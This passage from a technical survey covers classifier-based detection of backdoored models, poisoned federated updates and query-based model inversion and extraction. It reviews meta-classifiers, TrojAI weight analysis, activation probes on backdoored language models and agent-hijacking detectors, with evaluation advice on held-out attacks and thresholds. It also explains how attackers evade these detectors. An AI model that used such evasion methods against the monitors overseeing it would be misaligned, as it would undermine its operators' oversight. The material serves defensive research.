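| Five new trigger shapes, such as a heart | 0.967–0.999 | 0.894–0.976 |
| Trigger that shifts every class to the next one | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Backdoor added by altering a trained model | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The meta-classifier also worked on models trained on speech, electricity records and film reviews, with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00. It was less reliable on network designs it had not seen in training. Xu and colleagues took models that distinguish dogs from cats, trained the meta-classifier on five network designs and tested it on a sixth. They repeated this for each of the six designs and got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90.

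The backdoored training examples were important even though they didn't match every attack. Xu and colleagues also trained a version only on clean models, as an anomaly detector. It had an AUC of almost 1.00 on one set of electricity models but was no better than guessing on several other tasks.

An attacker who knows the exact meta-classifier and queries can defeat MNTD by training the backdoored model to score low on that meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues responded with a version that gives the meta-classifier secret random weights and tunes only the queries. This version still had an average AUC of about 0.89 against attackers who trained their models to evade their own randomly weighted copy.

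Some triggers defeat MNTD even when the attacker knows nothing about it. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on models with their smooth trigger, the AUC was 0.08, meaning that MNTD almost always ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Adding smooth triggers to the shadow models raised the AUC to 0.69, but accuracy was only 43%.

### What a later evaluation of MNTD found

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, a user needs a threshold as well as a good AUC. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that MNTD's published code used the median score of the test models as its threshold. This works well if half the test models have backdoors, but a user often has only one model to judge, and so has no group from which to take a median.

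Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models as the threshold. Accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. On digits, one meta-classifier's threshold was −4.69, while the median score of the test models was above 15, so the meta-classifier evidently labelled almost every model as backdoored.

The shadow models were trained for 100 passes through 2% of the data, and the test models for four passes through half of it. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the meta-classifier was sensitive to such differences in training, so they varied how they trained the test models.

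Training the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight passes instead of four lowered the AUC on small patches to nearly 0.5. Clean models scored higher the longer they trained, until their scores were close to those of backdoored models.

They then tested a larger network design, VGG11, which was not among the shadow models. When both clean and backdoored models were trained for 50 passes, the AUC was 0.43. When the clean models were trained for 100 passes and the backdoored ones for 50, it fell to 0.13. The new design may partly explain the first result, but only the extra training of the clean models can explain the further drop.

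Xu and colleagues varied the triggers widely but trained all the shadow models for a task in much the same way. The meta-classifier could therefore flag a model as backdoored because it was trained for longer, much as a prompt classifier can flag a prompt as an attack because of its dataset's formatting. Varying the training length, amount of data and network design among the shadow models should reduce this problem, but would require training more of them.

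Most users download a model because they lack the data or computing power to train one. MNTD is already difficult for them to use because it requires training thousands of models, even if these are small.

### The TrojAI competition

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the TrojAI research programme on backdoored models. In each round, NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) divides the main methods into weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave.

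ICSI, one of the teams that analyzed model weights, computed statistics for each layer, including the mean, spread and extremes of its weights. It then fed these statistics to a classifier such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees.

Other features came from singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. One of these features is the stable rank,

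$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

where the σₖ are the singular values and σ_max is the largest. Suppose a layer has four singular values of 3. Its stable rank is 36/9 = 4. If a backdoor strengthens one direction and raises its value to 6, the stable rank falls to 63/36 = 1.75. Real changes can be much smaller, which is why the team combined many statistics.

Another approach used logistic regression on the weights themselves. It first picked the 25 most informative groups of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. The table compares the AUCs of the two approaches. Reese and colleagues don't specify whether a random forest or boosted trees produced each score in the second column.

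| Round and task | Random forest or boosted trees, weight statistics | Logistic regression, selected weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
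| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Weight statistics worked very well in most rounds, and checking the whole set of models took less than an hour in every round but one. The exception was object detection, which took about 34 hours because the team computed singular values for many weights.

Results could change sharply even on the same kind of task. In the last malware round, the AUC was only 0.72, and the detector's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97. That is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

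The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two models can behave identically but store their weights in different places. This matters a great deal when each model starts from random weights, but little when all the models come from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning mostly leaves the neurons where they were.

Sorting the weights by size removes the effect of their order. For models trained from scratch on traffic signs, sorting raised the logistic regression's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But it discards useful information about position. In TrojAI, where many models began from pretrained networks, sorting lowered the AUC for one type of image model from 1.00 to 0.80. ICSI's statistics don't need sorting because they don't depend on the order of the neurons.

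With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the accuracy of ICSI's detector fell as the models it checked grew larger. A backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny weight changes, which are harder to detect than the bigger changes to a few weights that a small model needs. A large model also yields more features, so the classifier must train on more models to avoid overfitting, and producing those models takes a lot of compute.

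NIST also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Some did well only in their own round. One team's later entries also did better on earlier rounds, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model. These entries used various methods, so their results are only indirect evidence about random forests.

Weight analysis can detect a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger. In one experiment, researchers trained 400 small clothing classifiers and used a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Logistic regression on sorted weights had an AUC of up to 0.99, even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. This is encouraging, but 0.99 was the best result, and the experiment used only small models and two kinds of trigger.

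Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to detect. In a round on large language models, each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the top detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.00. On 12 other models that NIST had made with less reliable triggers, the AUCs varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in the question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that works only occasionally.

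Clean models caused false alarms when they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like a planted backdoor. A user may want to know about such a shortcut, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models. It is much slower than weight analysis, but it can produce a suspected trigger for the user to test on the model, while a random forest produces only a score. A user with many small models could sensibly screen them with weight statistics, then use trigger inversion on those that look suspicious or matter most.

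If the defender knows the trigger, a simple classifier can also monitor for the backdoor while the model runs. In the language-model round, linear probes on the model's activations distinguished triggered from ordinary text with a median AUC of 0.993. The result was similar when the ordinary text contained a false trigger, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting an inserted phrase. The average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to respond at a random later point.

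### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains a copy on its own records and sends its weight updates to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that any participant can plant a backdoor in that model. The server can't inspect the poisoned records because they never leave the participant's computer.

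The server's operator may be able to inspect the updates that participants send. To train a random forest to detect poisoned updates, the operator could simulate the training process with public data and make some of the participants malicious. For example, 100 simulated rounds with 18 honest participants and two attackers would give 1,800 benign updates and 200 poisoned ones. Useful features might include the update's size, how far its direction differs from the average, and which layers it changes most.

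Updates usually shrink as the model improves, so the operator should compare each one with others from the same round. All the updates from one simulation should go on the same side of the train-test split, as should all copies of one photograph.

The hardest part is simulating honest participants realistically. A hospital that treats a rare disease may send unusual updates because its patients are unusual. If the simulation gives every honest participant similar data, the random forest can learn to treat any unusual update as an attack. The shared model would then lose information that only that hospital could contribute. To look less unusual, an attacker can make each poisoned update smaller and spread the backdoor over many rounds.

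Some systems also encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum. This protects participants' privacy but leaves no individual updates to classify. The server can still check the shared model for a backdoor with MNTD or weight analysis, but a positive result won't identify who planted it.

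## Detecting model inversion from query records

A single inversion query may look harmless, so a detector has to judge a series of queries as a whole.

### How queries recover a face

To reconstruct a face from a name, Fredrikson and colleagues searched for the image that minimises the cost

$$c(x)=1-\tilde f_{\text{target}}(x)$$

where f̃_target(*x*) is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that image *x* shows the target. The search starts from a black image and repeats the step

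$$x_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla c(x_{i-1})$$

up to 5,000 times. The gradient ∇*c* measures how much each pixel affects the cost, and λ is the step size.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the gradient without sending the owner any queries. This took 1.4 seconds per face on the simplest of the three models. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the model's confidence changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 queries per step for a 10,304-pixel image. A network with one hidden layer needed about 3,100 steps, so reconstructing one face would take about 64 million queries. The query log would show nearly identical images and a slow rise in the model's confidence in one name.

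Newer attacks are harder to detect. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the 2015 attack from producing a recognisable face, but label-only attacks don't need the scores. One of these, BREPMI, tries random variations of its current image and uses the returned labels to estimate which direction leads further into the target's class. Attackers can also search an image generator's settings instead of changing pixels, as *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) does, so their queries can look like ordinary photographs of faces. The attack in *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) outperformed earlier query-only attacks with about 5% as many queries.

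### Membership inference and model extraction

Membership inference and model extraction also work through queries. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a photograph, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker wants a working copy of the model. Inversion instead recovers what *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) calls "aggregate details" of a class, such as a person's general appearance.

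An attacker can also extract a copy of the model and then invert the copy. According to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), reconstructing one face by querying the original model took about 20,600 queries, and all 40 faces in the dataset would have taken around 800,000. Extracting a copy first took about 20 times fewer queries. The owner's log would then contain only the extraction queries, so a detector trained only on inversion sessions could miss the attack.

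### From a query log to a feature row

The operator can summarise each account's queries over a fixed period with a few features:

- **Query rate.** Inversion usually takes many queries, though the more efficient attacks weaken this clue.
- **Distance between successive queries.** Small steps suggest a search. Pixel distance works for attacks that change pixels directly, but attacks that use an image generator may need a measure of visual similarity.
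- **Spread over classes.** An attack on one person returns that person's name unusually often.
- **Drift of confidence.** Confidence in the target tends to rise during an attack. The operator can record this even if the service returns only labels.
- **Share of unnatural inputs.** Black or noisy images are suspicious, but a generator can avoid them.

The invented log below shows six queries from one account. Distance is the average pixel change from the previous image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

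| Time | Top label | Confidence | Distance | Natural image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Person 17 | 0.21 | – | No |
| 10:00:01 | Person 17 | 0.24 | 0.02 | No |
| 10:00:02 | Person 17 | 0.30 | 0.03 | No |
| 10:00:03 | Person 4 | 0.28 | 0.02 | No |
| 10:00:04 | Person 17 | 0.39 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 10:00:05 | Person 17 | 0.46 | 0.02 | Yes |

The account sends one query a second, and the median distance is 0.02. Five of the six queries return Person 17, a share of 0.83. Confidence in that label rises by 0.25 between the first and last queries, and four of the six images look unnatural. These numbers form the first row of the table below, which also includes two invented benign accounts for comparison.

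| Account | Queries per minute | Median distance | Share of top label | Confidence change | Unnatural share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacker | 60 | 0.02 | 0.83 | +0.25 | 0.67 | Attack |
| Airport gate | 60 | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.00 | Benign |
| Door camera | 60 | 0.03 | 1.00 | +0.22 | 0.00 | Benign |

A random forest would train on thousands of such rows, each covering far more than six queries. It could easily distinguish the attacker from the airport gate, which photographs a different traveller each time. The door camera is harder to distinguish because it films one person walking closer, which produces similar images and rising confidence, as an attack does. Only the share of unnatural images clearly separates the two, and an attacker with an image generator could remove that difference. A sixth feature, the longest run of queries about one person, might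 help, since a visitor passes the camera in seconds and an attack may continue for hours.

### A direct test on inversion queries

No one appears to have published a test of a random forest, SVM or other supervised classifier trained on records of inversion queries. The closest evidence comes from *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which tested a similarity threshold on both inversion and membership inference attacks.

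PrivMon passes each query through AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and uses the network's activations φ to measure visual similarity. It then finds the two most similar images, *x₁* and *x₂*, among the last 5,000 queries and calculates

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_k)\|_2$$

If *D* is below 350, PrivMon refuses to answer the query. Ko and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing results on the same attacks and datasets they used to evaluate PrivMon, so the evaluation results may be somewhat optimistic.

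They tested it on two sets of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA, against BREPMI, an attack that needed more than 55,000 queries per person. The other two detectors in the table were Blacklight, which was built to detect adversarial inputs, and a version of PrivMon that compares pixels. Each cell gives the FaceScrub result first, then the CelebA result.

| Detector | AUC | Attack success | False-positive rate |
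|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% / 89% | – |
| PrivMon | 0.697 / 0.926 | 10% / 12% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Pixel version | 0.668 / 0.775 | 1% / 4% | 8.6% / 0.5% |
| Blacklight | 0.524 / 0.528 | 6% / 12% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Blacklight stopped at least as many attacks as PrivMon, even though its AUC was close to that of random guessing. The AUC covers all the queries in an attack, while the attack-success test assumes that the attacker gives up after a refusal. BREPMI's first queries are very similar to one another, so even a weak detector can refuse one of them. Ko and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid this by leaving out similar images at the start. The AUC therefore better measures how well each detector recognises the rest of the attack.

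They also simulated attackers who knew about the detector and either discarded images that PrivMon would flag as too similar or altered them to look less alike. PrivMon then missed every attack query, but the attacks succeeded at most 16% of the time. BREPMI needs similar images to estimate its next search direction, so avoiding detection made it much less effective.

An attacker can also evade PrivMon by spacing out queries. If they send only one for every 5,000 from other users, the window never contains two of them. Ko and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one face would then take almost 514 days, based on PrivMon's capacity of about 546,000 queries a day for these images. With ten times the traffic and the same window, it would take about 51 days. A more efficient attack would also take less time, so the window has to grow as traffic increases and attacks improve.

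### Evidence from model extraction

Researchers have tested more detectors on model extraction than on model inversion. The extraction results are only indirect evidence about inversion, because extraction queries usually cover many classes instead of closing in on one.

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that examines each client's queries separately. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same predicted class. In ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who creates images by taking fixed-size steps produces spikes instead. Once a client has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

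$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where *d₍ᵢ₎* are the distances in order of size, *d̄* is their mean, and *aᵢ* are fixed constants. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. The operator can choose the threshold from benign queries alone, which makes PRADA an anomaly detector.

On a handwritten-digit model, a threshold of 0.96 detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, a threshold of 0.87 missed one of the four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 detected that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of a sign it was approaching. As with the door camera, these innocent images were similar enough to look like a search.

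An attacker who knows how PRADA works can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries. The researchers estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the original attack. *D-ADD* (2025) describes an attack called KnockoffNets, which evades PRADA more easily by querying the model with natural images from other datasets. The distances between these images look much like those between ordinary queries.

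The closest example of a supervised detector is in *MLCapsule* (2018), which trained a neural network to recognise queries designed to reveal a model's architecture and training settings. It used 4,500 such query images and 4,500 ordinary handwritten digits, and the network was 100% accurate. However, all the attack images came from one method, and the network classified each image separately, so the result is weak evidence about inversion attacks whose individual queries look like ordinary faces.

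### Gradient inversion in federated learning

In federated learning, the server that collects participants' updates can be the attacker, using gradient inversion to reconstruct a participant's training data from those updates. The participant then has to detect the attack. The record consists of the models the server sends out and how they behave on the participant's data.

Some updates give away their data through simple division. In a linear layer, the weight gradient from one example is the input multiplied by some number, and the bias gradient is that same number. Dividing the first by the second gives the input. A batch of examples mixes the gradients together, so a malicious server can change the model to separate them. One attack gives every neuron in a layer the same weights but a different bias, so that each neuron responds only above its own cut-off. An example that activates neuron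 *r* but not neuron *r* + 1 is then the difference between the two:

$$\hat x=\frac{\nabla W_{r+1}-\nabla W_r}{\nabla b_{r+1}-\nabla b_r}$$

This recovers the input to that layer, which may be an internal representation that the server still has to convert back into an image.

Identical weights and neatly ordered biases are very unlikely to result from normal training. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) check for both. They also compare the new model with the participant's model from an earlier round, looking for sudden jumps in its errors or a collapse in gradient size. These checks catch attacks that learn their changes to the model instead of following a fixed procedure.

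The detector uses hand-set thresholds. It caught every attack in all 22 test settings, which covered four published attacks. With 100 participants, its false-positive rate was below 1% in every setting. With 10 participants, it was 34% in one setting and 24% in another, mostly because of the error checks. With stricter thresholds, these rates fell to about 4%, and the detector still caught nearly all attacks.

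A random forest could use the same measurements as features and learn how to weigh them. But Carletti and colleagues did not train one, and their results do not show that it would do better than the thresholds.

All four attacks were active, meaning that the server tampered with the model. In a passive attack, the server follows the normal procedure and analyses the updates afterwards, so participants have no tampering to detect. Passive attacks may be less of a concern for modern image models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) concluded that a passive server using optimisation is unlikely to reconstruct images from models built for high performance, even when an update comes from one image.

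### Split accounts and heavy users

An attacker can split 55,000 queries across 1,000 accounts so that each account sends only 55, too few for PRADA to start testing. A random forest that receives one row per account would get 1,000 rows that each describe a light user.

The operator can combine the query records of accounts that share a payment method, network address or pattern of activity. *ML Defense* (Hou, Qian and colleagues, 2019) proposes treating colluding users as "one giant user", but the operator first has to find out who is colluding. PrivMon avoids this problem by comparing each query with recent queries from all users, though this makes false alarms more likely when several customers send similar images. A face recognition service could also keep one record per recognised person, containing every query that returns that person's name. Most queries from an attack on one person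 would then be in the same record, however many accounts the attacker used.

A classifier can also mistake legitimate heavy users for attackers. Airports send many queries, cameras send long runs of similar frames, and software testers may submit the same photograph at 50 brightness levels. If the benign training records come mainly from light users, a random forest can learn to treat high volume or repetition as signs of an attack.

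More detailed similarity features may help detect inversion. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines such features for attacks that use queries to create adversarial inputs. The attack queries formed one dense cluster, while similar benign images formed several scattered clusters because of real differences such as viewing angle. An inversion detector could use the number and density of clusters as features, but it would need separate testing because inversion queries can drift further apart as the reconstruction changes.

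## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A detector's results depend heavily on how closely the test examples resemble the training examples. A sensible plan therefore runs several tests, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A matched test, on new examples of attack families in the training labels. A detector that fails this one needs better features or more data before any further testing.
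2. A held-out-family test, on an attack family with no training examples.
3. A test on data from a new source, such as another camera or another company's customers.
4. A test on a new target model, which matters most for detectors that use the model's activations.
5. A test against a detector-aware attacker, who knows the detector exists and tries to avoid it.

Changing one thing at a time between tests makes it easier to tell what caused a drop in detection performance. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) roughly follows this approach. The researchers first trained and tested a separate detector on each attack. They then trained one on PGD alone and tested it on four other attacks, and finally tested it against a detector-aware attacker.

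### Leaving out one family at a time

A full held-out-family test takes five steps:

1. Sort the attacks into families.
2. Set one family aside, together with some benign examples.
3. Train on everything else, and use only that data to choose the features, settings and threshold.
4. Score the examples that were set aside.
5. Repeat with each family in turn, and report every result as well as the average.

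Sorting attacks into familiar and new ones takes some judgement, because attacks with different names can be nearly the same. For example, PGD is hardly new to a detector trained on BIM, and AutoAttack is partly familiar to one trained on PGD. Researchers can also group attacks by the norm that limits the perturbation, as Eniser and colleagues did when they tested their random forest across norms.

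Benign examples also need to be split carefully between training and test data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test with seven attack families. Whenever it left a family out of training, it also left out the benign sessions from the same machines. Otherwise a detector could have labelled sessions based on which machine they came from.

Some unseen attack families are easy to detect. AdvGuard is a classifier for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), it caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across four left-out families, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so their prompts may have a lot in common. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports much worse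 results for a method that tracks how the unpredictability of a prompt's text changes from word to word. With its threshold tuned on the other families, the method had an average F1 between 0.45 and 0.49 on the left-out family.

Average recall can hide a serious weakness. A detector that catches 99% of attacks from four families and 5% from a fifth has an average recall of about 80% across the families, but an attacker who finds the fifth family will evade it nearly every time.

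### Many known attacks or one unknown attack

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) tested both training a detector on many attacks and using it on attacks it had not seen. Their detector records an input's path through the target model as a graph. The nodes hold activations, and the edges hold the weights that connect them. A graph neural network then labels the graph as benign or adversarial.

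A CIFAR-10 model was attacked with three white-box methods (FGSM, PGD and a PGD variant from AutoAttack) and three black-box methods (Square, SPSA and SIA).

| Training attacks | Test attacks | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The same one | 96.8–99.0% | 0.995–1.000 |
| All six | Each of the six | 99.8–100% | 1.000 |
| Three black-box | Each white-box | 96.7–100% | 0.999–1.000 |
| Three white-box | Each black-box | 98.3% | 0.998–1.000 |

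The detector in the second row handled six attacks almost perfectly, but it had trained on all six, so this is still a matched test. Ben Hmida and Khan make the same point and avoid calling the detector "attack-agnostic" based on this result. Only the last two rows involve unseen attacks, and these tests are demanding in one respect, since three attack families are missing from training at once.

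The test was otherwise easy, because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the 8/255 limit common in other studies. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would work on fainter attacks.

The last two tests also seem to have been very small. Their results differ by multiples of 3.33 percentage points, which suggests 30 clean and 30 attacked images per test. With 30 clean images, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.3%, so the recall that the paper lists at a false-positive rate of 1% can only be the recall with no false alarms.

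### New data and new target models

Fomin's tests on left-out datasets showed how much worse a prompt classifier can perform on a new source. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found an even larger drop for detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions. They trained five classifiers on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic records, and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

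A result like this could mean that the detector learned the wrong thing, or that the new data contain nothing useful to learn. To find out which, Abbasi and colleagues also trained the same kinds of classifier on AgentDojo. A logistic regression on the words in each record then had an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo data therefore did contain a useful signal, which the classifier trained on AgentDrift had not learned.

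Even the 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that searched for five fixed attack phrases had an AUC of 0.998. At least one of these phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the benign ones.

Changing the target model can cause a similar drop. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained several detectors on attacks against one image model and tested them on attacks against another. On images from the Square attack, an existing detector, listed as MD, had 85% recall on the original model and 10% on the new one. The paper's own detector fell from 98% to 93%.

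For agents, a new tool can have the same effect as a new model. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors trained with tool names by hiding more and more of those names. With every name hidden, the AUC of a recurrent neural network fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A logistic regression that never used tool names had been the weaker detector, but its AUC stayed at 0.830. The network's training data had included no unknown tools. Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training kept its false-positive rate at 7% or below, though its AUC still fell to 0.794.

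### Why AUC alone misleads

Two detectors can have the same AUC but perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any benign input and the other 20% like benign inputs. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B scores every attack like the top 20% of benign inputs. A random attack outscores the lower 80% of benign inputs and, on average, half of the rest, so B's AUC is also 0.9.

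At a false-positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 80% of attacks. Detector B catches only about 5%, because its threshold has to be so high that only the top twentieth of its attacks' score range lies above it. The AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates of 30% or 60% that no service could tolerate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends calculating the AUC only up to the highest false-positive rate the operator could handle.

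A good AUC also doesn't mean that the threshold is in the right place. Yang and colleagues' neural network had an AUC above 0.99 but an accuracy of 86% on the same unfamiliar attack.

Comparing detectors at different false-positive rates can be misleading. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's logistic regression caught more jailbreaks and indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged far more harmless prompts. When Fomin raised the regression's threshold until both detectors flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, the regression caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, less than half as many as Prompt Guard 2, and 20.5% of indirect injections, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2.

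### Fixing the threshold in advance

Researchers should fix the threshold before they score the unseen attack. If they choose the threshold that works best on that attack, they use information an operator won't have. The choice can make a large difference, since the best threshold for logistic regression in Fomin's tests was 0.01 on some left-out datasets and 0.73 on another.

An operator can use clean validation data to set the threshold without any examples of the new attack. The operator decides what share of clean inputs the detector may flag, runs the detector on clean inputs that were not in its training data, and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores above it.

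SAEgis, a detector for models that take both images and text, works this way. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes the method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers added one to an open model from the Qwen family, compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones, and kept the 256 features that responded most strongly to attacks. For a new image *x*, the score *N*(*x*) is the average number of these features active in each part of the image. The threshold is

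$$\tau=\text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\bigl\{N(x): x\in \text{clean validation images}\bigr\}$$

With α = 0.02, the alarm threshold is the 98th percentile of the detector's scores on 100 clean images, so about 2% of clean images should cause a false alarm.

The table shows the results on 100 clean and 100 attacked test images. The numbers of flagged clean images are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. SSA-CWA and M-Attack are methods for attacking such models.

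| Features and threshold from | Tested on | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, SSA-CWA | The same | 2 | 99 |
| Ordinary images, SSA-CWA | Medical images, SSA-CWA | 41 | 92 |
| Ordinary images, M-Attack | Medical images, M-Attack | 1 | 66 |
| Another set of ordinary images, SSA-CWA | The same images, M-Attack | 3 | 35 |

The detector met its 2% target on familiar images but missed it badly on medical ones. Clean medical images activated more of the features chosen for SSA-CWA, so the threshold was too low. With the features chosen for M-Attack, medical images scored lower, so the threshold was too high. A better threshold would help in both cases, but not in the last row, where the scores of clean and attacked images overlapped.

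Averaging the scores from three layers of the model raised recall on the unseen attack from 35% to 99%. It also cut the false alarm rate on medical images from 41% to 13%, which is still far above the 2% target.

The paper also tested an SVM that uses the model's attention. By the same calculation, the SVM flagged exactly two of the 100 clean images in all 27 tests. With a threshold fixed on separate images, that count would almost certainly have varied between tests, so the researchers may have set the threshold on the test images. The SVM's recall still varied widely. On one set of ordinary images, it caught 94% of attacks after training on similar images and 28% after training on medical ones.

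A threshold based on 100 clean images is also imprecise, because it depends on the two or three highest scores. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold directly from the data, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. About half the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above 5%.

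Their remedy is to set a slightly stricter threshold, using clean cases that the classifier did not train on. It works with random forests, SVMs and any other classifier that produces a score. To keep the false-positive rate below α, with a chance of at most δ of exceeding it, the operator needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

clean cases. For a rate of 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this gives 149 cases. With exactly that many, the threshold has to be the highest clean score. With 1,000 cases, the operator can choose a threshold that flags 12 of them, instead of the 20 that a simple 2% would suggest.

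The guarantee holds only if future clean inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so the operator needs to reset the threshold for each new source. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled records after moving a logistic regression to new domains. Its false-positive rate had risen to 50–72%, depending on the domain. The new thresholds lowered the average rate to 22–31%, compared with 19% on familiar data.

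### When attacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. The share is likely to be far smaller in real use. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate is the main limit on how useful an intrusion detector can be.

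Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 99 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours.

The share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

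$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps the recall at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |
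| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 90.8% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 benign inputs. Improving recall hardly helps, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would add only one true alarm to more than 10,000 alarms.

False alarms can still outnumber correct ones when attacks are more common. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that when 2% of sessions are attacks, a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.879 has a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

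The mix of benign inputs also affects precision. The same logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", benign sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

### How many clean cases it takes

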